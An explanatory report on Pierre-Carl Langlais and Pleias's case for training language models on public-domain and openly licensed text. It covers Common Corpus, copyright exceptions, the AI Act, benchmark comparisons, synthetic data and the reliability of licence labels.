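# Pierre-Carl Langlais on copyright, data provenance and training-data transparency

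## What does Langlais argue, and which legal terms does the argument use?

Pierre-Carl Langlais is a French digital humanities researcher and a co-founder of Pleias, a Paris company that trains language models. He argues that developers can build useful language models from text that is out of copyright or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and that they should record where each document came from. Most developers instead take the bulk of their text from the web, where authors and publishers usually hold the copyright and have given no permission, and rely on copyright exceptions whose scope is still disputed.

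Langlais came to the subject through his research on old newspapers and his work on Wikipedia. According to Internet Policy Review's profile, *Pierre-Carl Langlais*, he completed a doctorate at the Sorbonne in 2015 on the birth of financial journalism, has contributed to Wikipedia since 2006 and became one of its administrators in 2012. A CV from his research group, GRIPIC (2014), gives his Wikipedia user name as Alexander_Doria, and he posts on X as Alexander Doria. The CV also lists a January 2014 report on the legal status of content mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text. He wrote it with Lionel Maurel, a decade before Pleias existed, for the council that advises the French culture ministry on copyright. SCAI's *Pierre-Carl LANGLAIS* lists a 2018 book chapter he wrote on how a copyright exception for such mining took shape. Its French title translates as "Are robots readers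 like any others?"

Langlais also has a commercial interest in the answer. He founded Pleias in 2024 with Ivan Yamshchikov and Anastasia Stasenko (AI World, *Scaling AI responsibly*, 2025), and is its chief technology officer. Pleias's website offers business customers a "rights-cleared and provenance-based" dataset and a service that produces synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. The slides for *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn* (Langlais, 2025) first describe the company's services and then warn that businesses deploying a model are fully liable for it, which gives listeners who accept the warning a reason to become customers. However, anyone can download the dataset at the centre of his case for free, so outsiders can check much of what he says about it.

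### OpenAI's claim and the reply

Langlais set out to answer a claim best known in OpenAI's version. In written evidence to a UK House of Lords committee, dated 5 December 2023 and in circulation from January 2024, OpenAI (2024) stated that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It argued that copyright covers virtually every sort of human expression, including blog posts, forum posts, scraps of code and government documents. It added that a model limited to books and drawings more than a century old might make "an interesting experiment" but would not meet the needs of today's citizens.

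That passage conflates copyrighted text with text that nobody may reuse without asking. Many programmers and forum users hold the copyright in what they write but have given everyone permission in advance to copy it. Works of the US federal government have no copyright in the United States. Century-old books are therefore only part of what a developer can lawfully collect without negotiating with anyone. Read literally, though, OpenAI's sentence also covers openly licensed text, because an author who grants an open licence keeps the copyright.

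Langlais and his company first replied in March 2024, when they released the first version of Common Corpus. Pleias' *Releasing Common Corpus* describes it as 500 billion words from cultural heritage collections, all in the public domain. On 13 November 2024 they released an enlarged version of about two trillion tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads as single units. Pleias' *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (2024) lists scientific articles, computer code and official documents among the additions. On 5 December 2024 the company released Pleias 1.0, a family of small models pretrained on the corpus. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of text. Langlais and nine co-authors described the dataset in a June 2025 paper, which the International Conference on Learning Representations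 (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, published in 2026.

### Three claims of different strength

These texts make claims that need very different evidence. The most modest is that a developer can train a working language model on open data alone. Langlais wrote in the March 2024 announcement *Releasing Common Corpus*, which a French documentation service lists under his name, that the release aimed to show this was possible, "contrary to what most large AI companies claim". Nine months later, Pleias put it more boldly in *They Said It Couldn't Be Done*, the announcement of its models: "Training large language models required copyrighted data until it did not". One working model is enough to establish this claim, although the word "alone" needs some care because Pleias supplemented its corpus with more than 30 billion words of synthetic data.

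A more ambitious claim is that restricting the data reduces performance only slightly. Pleias wrote in November 2024 that the trade-off between openness and performance need not be heavy, which allows for some loss. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports more specifically that two small models trained on the dataset "perform comparably to other models of their size". Comparing models of equal size is a fair way to test the quality of the text, but it leaves out one disadvantage of openness, which is that a developer with little data cannot make good use of a much larger model. Common Corpus contains two trillion tokens, while the same paper puts the training data of recent well-documented models at 14 to 36 trillion.

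Langlais is not known to have claimed that models trained on open data can match the best proprietary ones. The Common Corpus paper, which he co-wrote, concludes that the corpus is "only large enough to train small models currently". In November 2024, the company had already written that even the combined open datasets were not enough to train models with much more than a few billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

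Observers supplied the stronger reading. Open Future's *Common Corpus public domain data set released* (2024) presented the project as a challenge to the belief that a model needs copyrighted text to compete with those of leading companies. Euronews Next went further and wrote that a French start-up had "proved" OpenAI wrong about tools such as ChatGPT, although Pleias had released the dataset but not yet the Pleias 1.0 models. The closest claim in the company's own material is in an advertisement, where Pleias says that a model it built for the Paris transport operator RATP beats closed models 200 times its size. That model was trained on synthetic data for a single task, finding safety signals in passengers' messages, so even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of general ability.

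OpenAI's claim was about the leading models, so a small model trained on open data does not refute it, though it does refute the broader claim that all language models need text taken without permission.

### Open, visible and pirated text

Copyright arises automatically when somebody writes something original, so a developer who wants to copy a text needs either permission or a reason why copyright does not apply. A developer needs no permission for text in the public domain, because its copyright has expired or never existed. The first release of Common Corpus, for example, included old American newspapers from the digital collection Chronicling America. In Europe, protection generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so someone has to establish when the author died. Pleias said the time this checking takes was one reason the first release held only part of what it had gathered.

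Openly licensed text is still under copyright, but its owner has given everyone permission in advance to use it, sometimes on conditions. Someone who uploads a YouTube video under the Creative Commons Attribution licence lets others copy and adapt it as long as they name the author. Langlais and colleagues collected transcripts of 2,063,066 such videos. Other licences add a share-alike condition, which requires anyone who publishes an adaptation to apply the same licence to it. The question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, also in the corpus, uses one of these licences.

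Publicly visible text is not necessarily in the public domain, though the two are easily confused. Anyone can read a news article on a publisher's free website, but the publisher keeps its rights and has not agreed to copying. Web crawls, which are text that programs copy automatically from websites, consist largely of such material, mostly without any record of its copyright status. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on a similar open dataset in English, states that most legal systems protect much of the text on the web. With pirated text, even the copy that the developer obtains is unauthorised. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* recounts the standard example, Books3, a collection of pirated books that the research group EleutherAI included in a widely used dataset called the Pile.

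Langlais uses "open data" to mean text in the public domain or under an open licence. In *Announcing Common Corpus*, Stasenko and Langlais define "open" strictly, as data that is both accessible and under permissive licences. They also ask for documentation of provenance, which records where a document came from, its licence, and how it was processed. Many AI researchers call any dataset they can download "open", but a dataset's licence may cover only the compilation, not the texts in it. The Semantic Scholar corpus of 81.1 million articles, for example, has an open licence for its catalogue data, while the authors keep the copyright in their papers. Pleias has not always followed its own definition. Its November 2024 post counted FineWeb and Dolma, both built largely from web crawls, among the "large, open datasets" that Common Corpus builds on, whereas the later paper classes Dolma and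 FineWeb's successor as not open.

### Fair use, text and data mining, and the AI Act

A developer who uses other people's copyrighted text without a licence needs a legal exception. In the United States that is usually fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. Courts apply it case by case and weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. The dispute over AI training is mainly about purpose and market effect. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training*, an opinion piece, sides with developers and argues that training is "highly transformative" because it serves a purpose the original works did not have. Rightsholders reply that a model can flood the market with text that competes with the works it was trained on. Because courts judge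 each use separately, a developer may learn only in court, years after training, whether the copying was lawful.

The European Union has no general doctrine of this sort. Its 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM). Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) describes them as mandatory, meaning that every member state must have them. Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot exclude this by contract. Article 4 allows anyone to copy works for automated analysis for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work, so pirated books are a harder case than news articles.

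The reservation under Article 4 is the opt-out. For online material it should be machine-readable, such as an instruction in a website's settings asking crawlers not to visit. In its evidence to the Lords, OpenAI mentioned a tool of this type that lets sites refuse its crawler, GPTBot. There is no single agreed format, and Open Future's proposals include standard opt-out protocols. Neither exception gives a developer a general right to publish the copied texts for others to use. For Langlais, who wants to release datasets as well as train on them, this is the main defect of the European rules.

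The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves those exceptions unchanged and adds two duties for providers of general-purpose models, in force since August 2025. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting opt-outs. It must also publish a training-data summary, which describes the content it used for training. The summary must be detailed enough to help rightsholders pursue their interests but need not list every work, so a novelist may learn that a provider trained on a large collection of books without learning whether a particular novel was among them. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's other paperwork, but not from these two duties.

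### AI as a commons

Langlais's reasons go beyond staying within the law. In April 2024, he gave a talk on AI as a commons to a community run by Open Future, a European think tank. A commons is a resource that many people share and maintain under common rules, as volunteers do with Wikipedia. Open Future's account of the talk, *Common Corpus* (2024), says Langlais applied this idea to the whole life of a model. Developers would gather openly licensed and culturally varied text, publish both the data and the models, and let communities adapt the models to their own needs through fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training. One of his examples was Albert, an assistant for questions about French administration that public employees had helped to fine-tune. He thought language models were at that time "a corrosive force for the Digital Commons" because companies treated whatever was online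 as free material for commercial products.

Publishers had begun to sell AI companies access to their archives, but according to Open Future's account, only the largest firms can afford such deals. Langlais told Euronews Next that the agreement between OpenAI and the newspaper Le Monde was "a really big concern", because a leading French paper might come to depend on an American company. He hoped a free corpus would encourage competition. It might do so for small models, but the corpus contains hardly any recent journalism, so developers who need it gain little.

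Langlais's argument rests on the view that a language model's capacities come directly from its training corpus. He opened the April talk with this claim and denied that AI is an autonomous intelligence. If so, whoever selects the texts also selects the languages, styles and assumptions that the model will pass on, and the selection is a cultural and political act. The question, he said, is "what ideology and culture we are going to reproduce". Model design and later stages of training matter too, but the conclusion holds as long as the texts strongly influence the model. The same reasoning applies to Common Corpus, whose largest collection in November 2024 consisted mainly of public-domain books and newspapers. Langlais acknowledged to Euronews Next that old texts bring dated language and may raise different ethical problems.

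## How capable are models trained only on open data?

Models trained only on open data can match older models of similar size but remain far behind the leading ones. The strongest result comes from a team separate from Pleias, whose 7-billion-parameter models roughly equalled models Meta released in 2023. Langlais's models are smaller and have more mixed results. His newest models were trained on far less text, but models from Google and Alibaba generated most of it, so his results with them are weak evidence about open data alone.

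### What Common Corpus contains

In the 2026 version of their paper, Langlais and colleagues divide the 517 million documents in Common Corpus into six collections.

| Collection | Main contents | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | Old books and newspapers | 886 | 44% |
| Open Government | Financial, legal and administrative documents | 407 | 20% |
| Open Code | Software under permissive licences | 283 | 14% |
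| Open Science | Articles, theses, clinical trials | 281 | 14% |
| Open Web | Wikipedia, Wikisource, YouTube transcripts, Stack Exchange | 73 | 4% |
| Open Semantic | Facts from the database Wikidata, written out as short phrases | 68 | 3% |

English accounts for 969 billion tokens, a little under half. French follows with 275 billion and German with 112 billion. Nine languages, including Latin, have at least 10 billion tokens each. Coverage of non-European languages is thin. The corpus has less Chinese (2.2 billion tokens) than Maltese (3.6 billion), probably because the EU publishes its laws in Maltese.

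Very little of the text in Common Corpus appears in the usual training data. Langlais and colleagues examined the thousand largest websites in the web dataset FineWeb and found that under 2% of pages and 1% of domain names overlapped with the corpus. A developer who already has a web crawl would therefore gain mostly new text by adding Common Corpus, but a model trained on the corpus alone misses most of what people write on ordinary websites.

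### The open data paradox

The paper attributes the low overlap to an "open data paradox", in which large sources of open text are hard to find online and even rarer in the main training datasets. Libraries keep millions of scanned books in their own archives, which developers have to request in bulk or extract one collection at a time. Crawlers that visit a scientific article usually save the web page with the abstract and miss the PDF with the full text. Wikidata distributes its facts in a format designed for exchange between databases, so Pleias and Wikimedia Deutschland had to turn them into phrases a language model could learn from.

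Openly licensed web pages are also difficult to identify because a Creative Commons logo on a blog may cover one photograph and none of the writing. Software that searches a crawl for such logos will therefore collect some text that nobody has licensed.

If the paradox is real, more collecting would expand the corpus beyond two trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* draws about three trillion tokens from PDFs alone, which gives some idea of what crawl-based datasets had been missing, though that figure is not limited to openly licensed text. Hugging Face also describes Common Corpus as smaller in scale and "less systematically analyzed", a fair criticism in 2025, when few outsiders had tested it.

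### Results from Pleias's first models

Pleias trained two of its Pleias 1.0 models, from December 2024, further, specifically to answer questions from supplied documents. It then generated questions and small sets of documents in several languages, had pairs of models answer the questions, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick the better answer. From these results it gave the models Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

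Pleias's 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 1137.5, just ahead of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 (1118.1) and well behind Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (1294.6). On the usual Elo scale, the Pleias model would win about 53% of its comparisons with the Llama model and 29% with the Qwen model.

Pleias built this test itself and had trained its models for this kind of task, while the rivals were general-purpose assistants. A 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM also ranked above the 1.7-billion-parameter version, which suggests that the tournament does not track general ability closely. Two public tests that Pleias did not write, HotPotQA and 2wiki, provide somewhat better evidence. GENCI, the French agency that gave Pleias supercomputer time, reports that later Pleias models for the same task beat other models with under 4 billion parameters on both tests.

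In their paper, Langlais and colleagues tested the general-purpose versions. The 350-million-parameter model was trained on a filtered half of Common Corpus, about one trillion tokens. The 1.2-billion-parameter model was trained on the whole corpus, plus three passes over the filtered half. In all three tests, which cover many languages, the model chooses between two options, so guessing would score about 50%. It picks the grammatical sentence in MultiBLiMP, the ending that fits a short story in XStoryCloze, and the more likely cause or effect of an event in XCOPA.

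| Model | MultiBLiMP | XStoryCloze | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 350M | 77.4% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 76.2% | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| XGLM 564M | 71.1% | 53.7% | 55.0% |
| BLOOM 560M | 68.3% | 53.2% | 54.1% |
| Pleias 1.2B | 79.7% | 52.6% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 79.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| XGLM 1.7B | 71.0% | 56.9% | 57.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 69.9% | 51.7% | 51.8% |

Both Pleias models do well on grammar. On the two tests of understanding, the smaller model comes last in its group and scores barely above chance, though the others are only a few points better. The larger model beats only OLMo, which was trained mainly on English, and trails Google's Gemma 3 by five to seven points. "Comparable" is therefore a reasonable description of the smaller model but a generous one of the larger. None of these tests covers mathematics, programming or factual knowledge.

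### Tests by other teams

The Common Pile, the similar dataset in English, was used to train two larger models called Comma. Each has 7 billion parameters, and one was trained on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both were competitive with Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. The Comma models are better evidence for Langlais's general claim than his own models, because 7 billion parameters is enough for a useful general model. But the Llama models they were compared with date from 2023, and Meta and its competitors have since trained on far more text.

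Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) made the most tightly controlled comparison, in *MixtureVitae*. They trained the same model designs, with between 130 million and 1.7 billion parameters, separately on each dataset with identical settings, then averaged the results of ten standard tests in English. The datasets included Common Corpus, its English portion, the text behind Comma and several web crawls. After training on 300 billion tokens, models trained on two filtered web datasets, Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM, scored highest. Those trained on the team's own dataset, MixtureVitae, scored close to them, and those trained on the existing open datasets scored well below it.

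Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so differences in dataset size cannot explain this result. Token for token, the existing open datasets seem less useful for these tests than the best web text. A larger Common Corpus with the same mix of material might therefore still lag behind.

MixtureVitae narrowed the gap by adding worked examples of reasoning and of following instructions, many of them synthetic. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper by Pleias and university researchers with Langlais as a contact author, cites it as evidence for "the viability of a fully open approach". But Nguyen and colleagues use a looser standard than Langlais. They accept government web pages without an explicit licence, arguing that this is fair use. They find other pages by searching for licence names, a type of method that Langlais and his co-authors consider unreliable. The result is therefore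 stronger evidence for training on lower-risk text than for training on strictly open text.

### What it costs to respect opt-outs

A less demanding approach is to keep using the web but drop sites that refuse AI crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects model performance in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational value, and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained two otherwise identical models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full dataset and one from the reduced dataset.

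Across ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5% and the model trained without the opted-out data averaged 42.8%, so excluding that data did not measurably lower the score. The team also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, and the average was still 42.6%. They attribute this to other websites republishing much of the news.

In narrower areas, the model that respected opt-outs did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead it. It also did worse on medical knowledge, because large medical publishers block crawlers. When Fan and colleagues added the blocked medical pages back late in a longer training run, the score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, rose from 61.4% to 63.0%.

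The paper calls its reduced dataset "fully open", but nearly all of that text is still under copyright, and its owners have not opted out. The experiment removed 8% of a web dataset, whereas Langlais would remove nearly all of it. It shows that respecting opt-outs reduces capability little at this size, but not that a developer can do without the web. The result supports the policy that *Apertus* (2025) describes for a family of Swiss models, whose developers removed opted-out sites from FineWeb, including pages crawled before the sites opted out.

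### Is the text too old?

Old books and newspapers make up 44% of Common Corpus, and many date from the 18th and 19th centuries. A model trained on them may pick up outdated facts, offensive attitudes and text-recognition errors from scanned pages.

Langlais and his colleagues have dealt most thoroughly with the attitudes in historical text. They built a classifier, Celadon, to find harmful passages in several languages, and used it to filter the corpus. Pleias then wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful output and had people grade the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Its 350-million-parameter model gave harmful answers to 22.9% of the prompts, against 37.4% for SmolLM, which is about the same size. Its 1.2-billion-parameter model did so for 32.4%, against 41.4% for OLMo. On a public test of social bias in French, though, the smaller Pleias model did slightly worse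 than SmolLM. Pleias chose the prompts and the models to compare against, but the results suggest that a model trained on filtered historical text need not be more offensive than one trained on web text.

Missing knowledge is harder to fix. The rest of the corpus is more recent, with government documents up to 2024, but these do not make up for the lack of current journalism. The finding that news barely matters depended on thousands of other websites repeating the news, and Common Corpus leaves out nearly all of them, so the finding is not reassuring here.

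Langlais and colleagues also see advantages in old text. Its variety of styles could help with creative writing, and each document includes its date where known, so developers can drop whatever is too old. They do not compare models trained with and without the historical text, which would directly test whether it helps or harms.

### Is there enough text?

A rule of thumb from 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model used to test it, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. By this rule, two trillion tokens are enough for a model with 100 billion parameters, far larger than any that Pleias or the Common Pile team has trained. The scale objection would then seem to fail.

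However, the rule only covers how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text. A model keeps improving well beyond 20 tokens per parameter, and a small model is cheaper to run, so developers now train small models on enormous amounts of text. Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. For that small model, this is 60,000 tokens per parameter. At the same ratio, Common Corpus would be enough for a model of about 33 million parameters.

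Pleias did not follow the 20-token rule either. Its 350-million-parameter model was trained on nearly 3,000 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the corpus supports a model of about 700 million parameters. The larger Comma model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 290 tokens for each. A developer can also repeat text, as Pleias did, though with diminishing benefit. The answer therefore depends on how good a model has to be for its size. If it has to compete with current models, the objection is sound, and the paper that Langlais co-wrote accepts it.

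One reply is that better text can make up for having less of it. *It's All Training* offers some support for this. It used an outside classifier to score English documents for educational value from 0 to 5. Common Corpus averaged 1.49, above FineWeb at 1.21 but below Nemotron-CC at 1.72. The sample was only 100 documents per dataset, but the order fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that well-curated web text can beat text selected for its licence.

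Another reply is that many users need a small model for one job. In the same paper, the team further trained a 600-million-parameter model on telecommunications material, which raised its score on a public telecoms test from 41.6% to 56.7%. This is useful to a telecoms company, but it doesn't show how capable models trained only on open data are in general.

### Making more text from Wikipedia

Langlais's main answer since late 2025 has been synthetic data. In a December 2025 talk, Langlais conceded that open datasets can be excellent but too small, and proposed expanding them with synthetic data. Pleias had released its first attempt at this, *SYNTH* (2025), a month earlier, and *It's All Training* describes it in detail.

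The team began with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them from a list of 50,000 topics that volunteer editors consider vital. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote example questions, answers and chains of reasoning, which the team used to fine-tune smaller models for each step. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 wrote questions about each passage. Another model received each question with the passage and a related passage, then wrote out the reasoning and the answer. For arithmetic, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 worked from about 3,000 problem templates in which software varied the numbers. The process turned about 80 million tokens of source text into nearly 80 billion tokens of training text in eight languages.

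Pleias then trained several models on the result. In November 2025, it called one of them, the 321-million-parameter Baguettotron, best in its class. The model's accompanying page, *Baguettotron*, puts it close to Qwen's 0.6-billion-parameter model. But an outside leaderboard, Universal Computing Research's *Small language model evaluation*, ranks it below a SmolLM2 model less than half its size.

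In the 2026 paper's fuller results, Pleias's best models trail Qwen's 0.6-billion model by 4.7 percentage points on 22 multiple-choice tests and by 0.7 points on eight tests with open answers, though they were trained on at least 80 times fewer tokens.

In the same paper, the team trained identical models with 600 million parameters on SYNTH and on ordinary English Wikipedia. The SYNTH model got 42.2% of the multiple-choice questions right, while the Wikipedia model got 26.1%, about what guessing would give, even after extra training in how to answer. Both datasets are based on openly licensed articles, so the difference must come from what the generator models did with them. Companies trained those generator models on trillions of tokens of other text. Whether or not their output counts as clean, the experiment cannot establish that open text alone would have produced the same skill.

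The method also limits the range of subjects a model can describe accurately. The team asked their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion at a time, to describe 600 subjects from Wikipedia articles outside the original selection. It declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% for subjects covered in its training. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable facts were correct, compared with 82% for the covered subjects. A comparable model trained on web text declined for 7% and was right 81% of the time. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but a model needs broader sources to cover more subjects. The team acknowledges this "hard ceiling" and suggests adding more of Wikipedia.

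### Distance from the frontier

Pleias wrote that fully synthetic training would not yet produce "a 'gpt-5 at home'", referring to OpenAI's leading model at the time. As of late 2026, the best models complete long programming projects and solve open problems in mathematics, while Pleias's 600-million-parameter model answers 42% of multiple-choice questions correctly. *It's All Training* lists code generation and multi-step tasks with external tools as future work. The model could not call such tools until the team trained it further. It then scored 53% on a standard test of that skill.

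## Why does he want the origin of training data documented, and how reliable is the record?

Langlais and Pleias say that documenting where training text comes from lets other researchers repeat the work, outsiders audit it, and users learn what shaped a model. They also say it makes the developer safer if the law changes. The record in Common Corpus is good enough for a stricter developer to filter the text by licence, but some of its licence labels come from unreliable sources, and it does not show which texts a language model has rewritten.

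### Datasets that disappeared

If the legal status of a dataset is unclear, its publisher may have to withdraw it, and nobody can then repeat the experiments that used it. Langlais and colleagues give four examples. Books3, a collection of pirated books, went offline after a takedown notice under US copyright law. A similar notice removed MATH, a widely used test of mathematical ability, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. The developer of GEITje, a Dutch language model, withdrew it after complaints about the text collection behind it. The publishers of LAION, an image dataset, took it down because researchers had found child sexual abuse images in it, and released it again after removing the suspected images.

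LAION does not fit the argument well, because correct licences would not have kept those images out. The other three cases support it, and *The Common Pile v0.1* reports that the Pile, which contained Books3, was also the target of takedown notices. In *Open Data Flows*, the slides for his December talk, Langlais (2025) adds that secrecy protects closed companies from this problem, since rightsholders cannot easily demand the removal of a dataset they have never seen. The losses therefore fall mainly on those who publish their data, often individuals or small research groups.

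Permission to publish protects a dataset, and a record of origin lets other people check that the permission exists. A record alone would not have saved the Pile. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), which Langlais co-signed, EleutherAI openly stated that the dataset included unlicensed text.

### Audits, trust and changing law

Langlais and colleagues argue that accountability requires auditors to read the training text, so they want developers to be able to publish it legally, even in countries without fair use. They cite an earlier audit that found large numbers of phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses in popular datasets. One of those datasets, RedPajama, consists largely of web crawls, so auditors needed access to the text but did not need it to be openly licensed. However, Open Future reports that university lawyers, fearing lawsuits,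 routinely advise research labs not to publish their full training datasets.

The case for trust depends on Langlais's view that a model's capacities come from its corpus. *Data Commons*, a slide deck by Langlais and Stasenko, lists cultural bias and the treatment of different languages among the problems that a corpus raises. Someone who knows what is in the corpus can look for these problems in the model. However, Langlais also suggests that the outsourced workers who help refine models may pass on their own conversational style, according to Open Future's account of his April 2024 talk. This happens after pretraining, so documenting the pretraining text would not reveal it.

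Trust also matters commercially. GENCI writes that opaque training data limits the use of models in healthcare, finance and public services, where organisations need to trace what they rely on. In his slides, Langlais warns businesses that they cannot be sure a model will handle their internal documents, which may be very different from the web pages it was trained on. He says half of crawled texts have fewer than 300 words. But he also concedes in the slides that "Most people don't care (even regulators)", so the demand for provenance may be smaller than the argument implies.

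Pleias makes the argument from legal certainty in the June 2026 study by Open Future and the Polish foundation Centrum Cyfrowe. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for a larger public domain, commissioned the study, according to its *New study* (2026). The researchers held eight in-depth interviews with technical, legal and data experts from seven European projects. They do not name the person who spoke for Pleias, so the answers cannot be attributed to Langlais.

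The study describes Pleias's use of open data as "regulatory hedging". The company's representative said it was unclear which data developers may use and added, "I'm pretty sure the laws will change, one way or another." Pleias regards open data as compliant under any copyright regime and as a way to avoid the cost of copyright vetting. The study is based on eight interviews with hand-picked experts, so it can show what a Pleias representative thinks but not how common that view is among developers.

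The claim about vetting is hard to accept. Checking copyright terms held back part of Pleias's own first release, and the best-practices paper describes assembling public-domain books as one of the most time-consuming tasks in building the Common Pile, because someone has to reconcile the records of different library catalogues. Open data shifts much of the legal work to the collection stage, where whoever builds the dataset has to do it.

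### How Common Corpus establishes that a text is free

Each document in Common Corpus has metadata fields, including an identifier that often links to the original, a licence, a title and a date where known. The "creator" field names the institution that published, collected or curated the document, which may not be the author.

Langlais and colleagues established the licence differently for each kind of source. For most scientific articles, they relied on OpenAlex, an open catalogue that lists each article's licence and links to its full text. They kept articles marked as public domain, Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY) or Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike (CC BY-SA). For software, they kept files under permissive licences and linked each one to its original on the code-sharing site GitHub.

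For old books and newspapers, they generally accept the word of established libraries and archives. Where they could not rely on such a guarantee, they ran their own check. Stefan Zweig's novel *Beware of Pity*, first published in German in 1939, shows how it works:

1. The team identifies the author and the year of death, using library records and Wikidata. Zweig died in 1942.
2. For an author from outside the United States, it adds 70 years to the year of death. Zweig's protection ended with 2012, so the novel passes.
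3. For an American author, it adds 95 years to the year of publication instead. If Zweig had been American, the novel would be excluded until 2035.
4. If the author is unknown, it accepts only works published before 1884. A copy of the novel with no author in the catalogue would therefore fail.

The year 1884 comes from subtracting 70 from 2024 twice. The team assumes that an unknown author died within 70 years of publication, then allows another 70 years for the copyright to expire. One appendix gives the rule as "after 1884", but this must be a mistake, since the descriptions of individual collections say "prior to 1884". The team also holds that scanning an old work creates no new rights, citing the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

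The check has a gap because a work can be out of copyright in one country and protected in another. In the United States, copyright in a book of this age generally lasts for 95 years from publication, whatever the author's nationality. *Beware of Pity* is therefore out of copyright in the EU but protected in the United States until the end of 2034. An American developer who copied it from a dataset that had passed this check would still need permission or a fair-use defence. *The Common Pile v0.1* avoids this problem for American users by selecting books published before 1929. Pleias's view that open data complies with any copyright regime is too strong for books like Zweig's.

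The Common Corpus paper describes a collection of European newspapers with articles published as late as 1990, and journalists working then cannot have been dead for 70 years. The team's own rules would have excluded those issues. Unless later filtering removed them, their legal status depends on what the libraries declared.

### Wrong and missing labels

A licence label can be wrong even when the dataset's compilers copy it faithfully. This can happen through "licence laundering", where someone who does not own a work redistributes it under an open licence. To reduce this risk, the Common Pile team excluded YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts, and OpenAlex. Common Corpus includes both, and OpenAlex supplies 192 billion of its tokens, about a tenth of the total.

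The Common Pile team hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original material and transcribed 1.1 million videos. Common Corpus has transcripts of almost twice as many videos, selected by their licence on YouTube. The Common Pile team criticises the reliability of these sources but does not count the wrong labels in Common Corpus, so the size of the problem is unknown. It also acknowledges that its own dataset may contain mislabelled text.

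Other labels are missing or vague. Langlais says in his slides that all 500 million documents are associated with an open licence. In the paper, he and his colleagues say only that they include the licence and source address for "the vast majority" of the corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* objects that Common Corpus does not keep full licence information for every document.

The paper's figures support this objection. The ten most common labels cover 1,751 billion tokens, and one of them, covering 10 billion, is just "Open license". The other 248 billion tokens, about an eighth of the corpus, would need more than 130 further labels, because no other label covers more than 1.9 billion. Some of these tokens are probably software under rarer licences, but many may have no label at all.

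Where the labels are present, they let a developer who disagrees with Langlais about what counts as open still use some of his work. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, describe a dataset for a Dutch language model that reuses parts of Common Corpus. They applied stricter rules than Langlais, such as accepting software under only four common types of licence.

### Attribution and share-alike

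Even if a work's licence is labelled correctly, a model trained on it may not be able to meet the licence's conditions. When Pleias released its first models, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison noted that people had already raised this problem, and pointed out that most open-source software licences require attribution, as does Wikipedia's (*New Pleias 1.0 LLMs trained exclusively on openly licensed data*, 2024).

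A dataset can meet this condition by naming the author alongside each text, although the "creator" field in Common Corpus is not designed for this. The condition is harder for a model to meet, because many documents may have influenced a single sentence. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes tracing a model's output to the texts behind it as an active area of research. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) treats dataset-level attribution as a prerequisite for attributing individual outputs. Common Corpus partly provides dataset-level attribution.

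Share-alike licences pose a larger risk because the law has not settled whether a model is an adaptation of its training text and must therefore carry the same licence. Van Oort and colleagues assume that it could be, because training transforms the text into the model's parameters and models can memorise passages. They therefore excluded all share-alike text, including Wikipedia, and used facts from Wikidata instead. Open Future calls the loss of Wikipedia "a significant downgrade" to the training data. GPT-NL, the project behind the model, plans to sell commercial licences, so it has a practical reason to avoid share-alike terms.

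Common Corpus accepts share-alike text, and 75 billion of its tokens are labelled CC BY-SA. But Pleias released its first models under Apache 2.0, which has no share-alike condition. If courts decide that models are adaptations of their training data, Pleias may have used the wrong licence, and its precaution against changes in the law would fail for this text. If courts decide that they are not, GPT-NL had no need to leave out Wikipedia.

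Share-alike text makes up less than 4% of Common Corpus, so Pleias could remove it without losing much text. SYNTH is more exposed to the share-alike objection because nearly all its knowledge comes from Wikipedia. Langlais and Pleias appear not to have answered the objection publicly. They do say in their paper that users can filter the corpus by licence, but this does not help with models Pleias has already trained.

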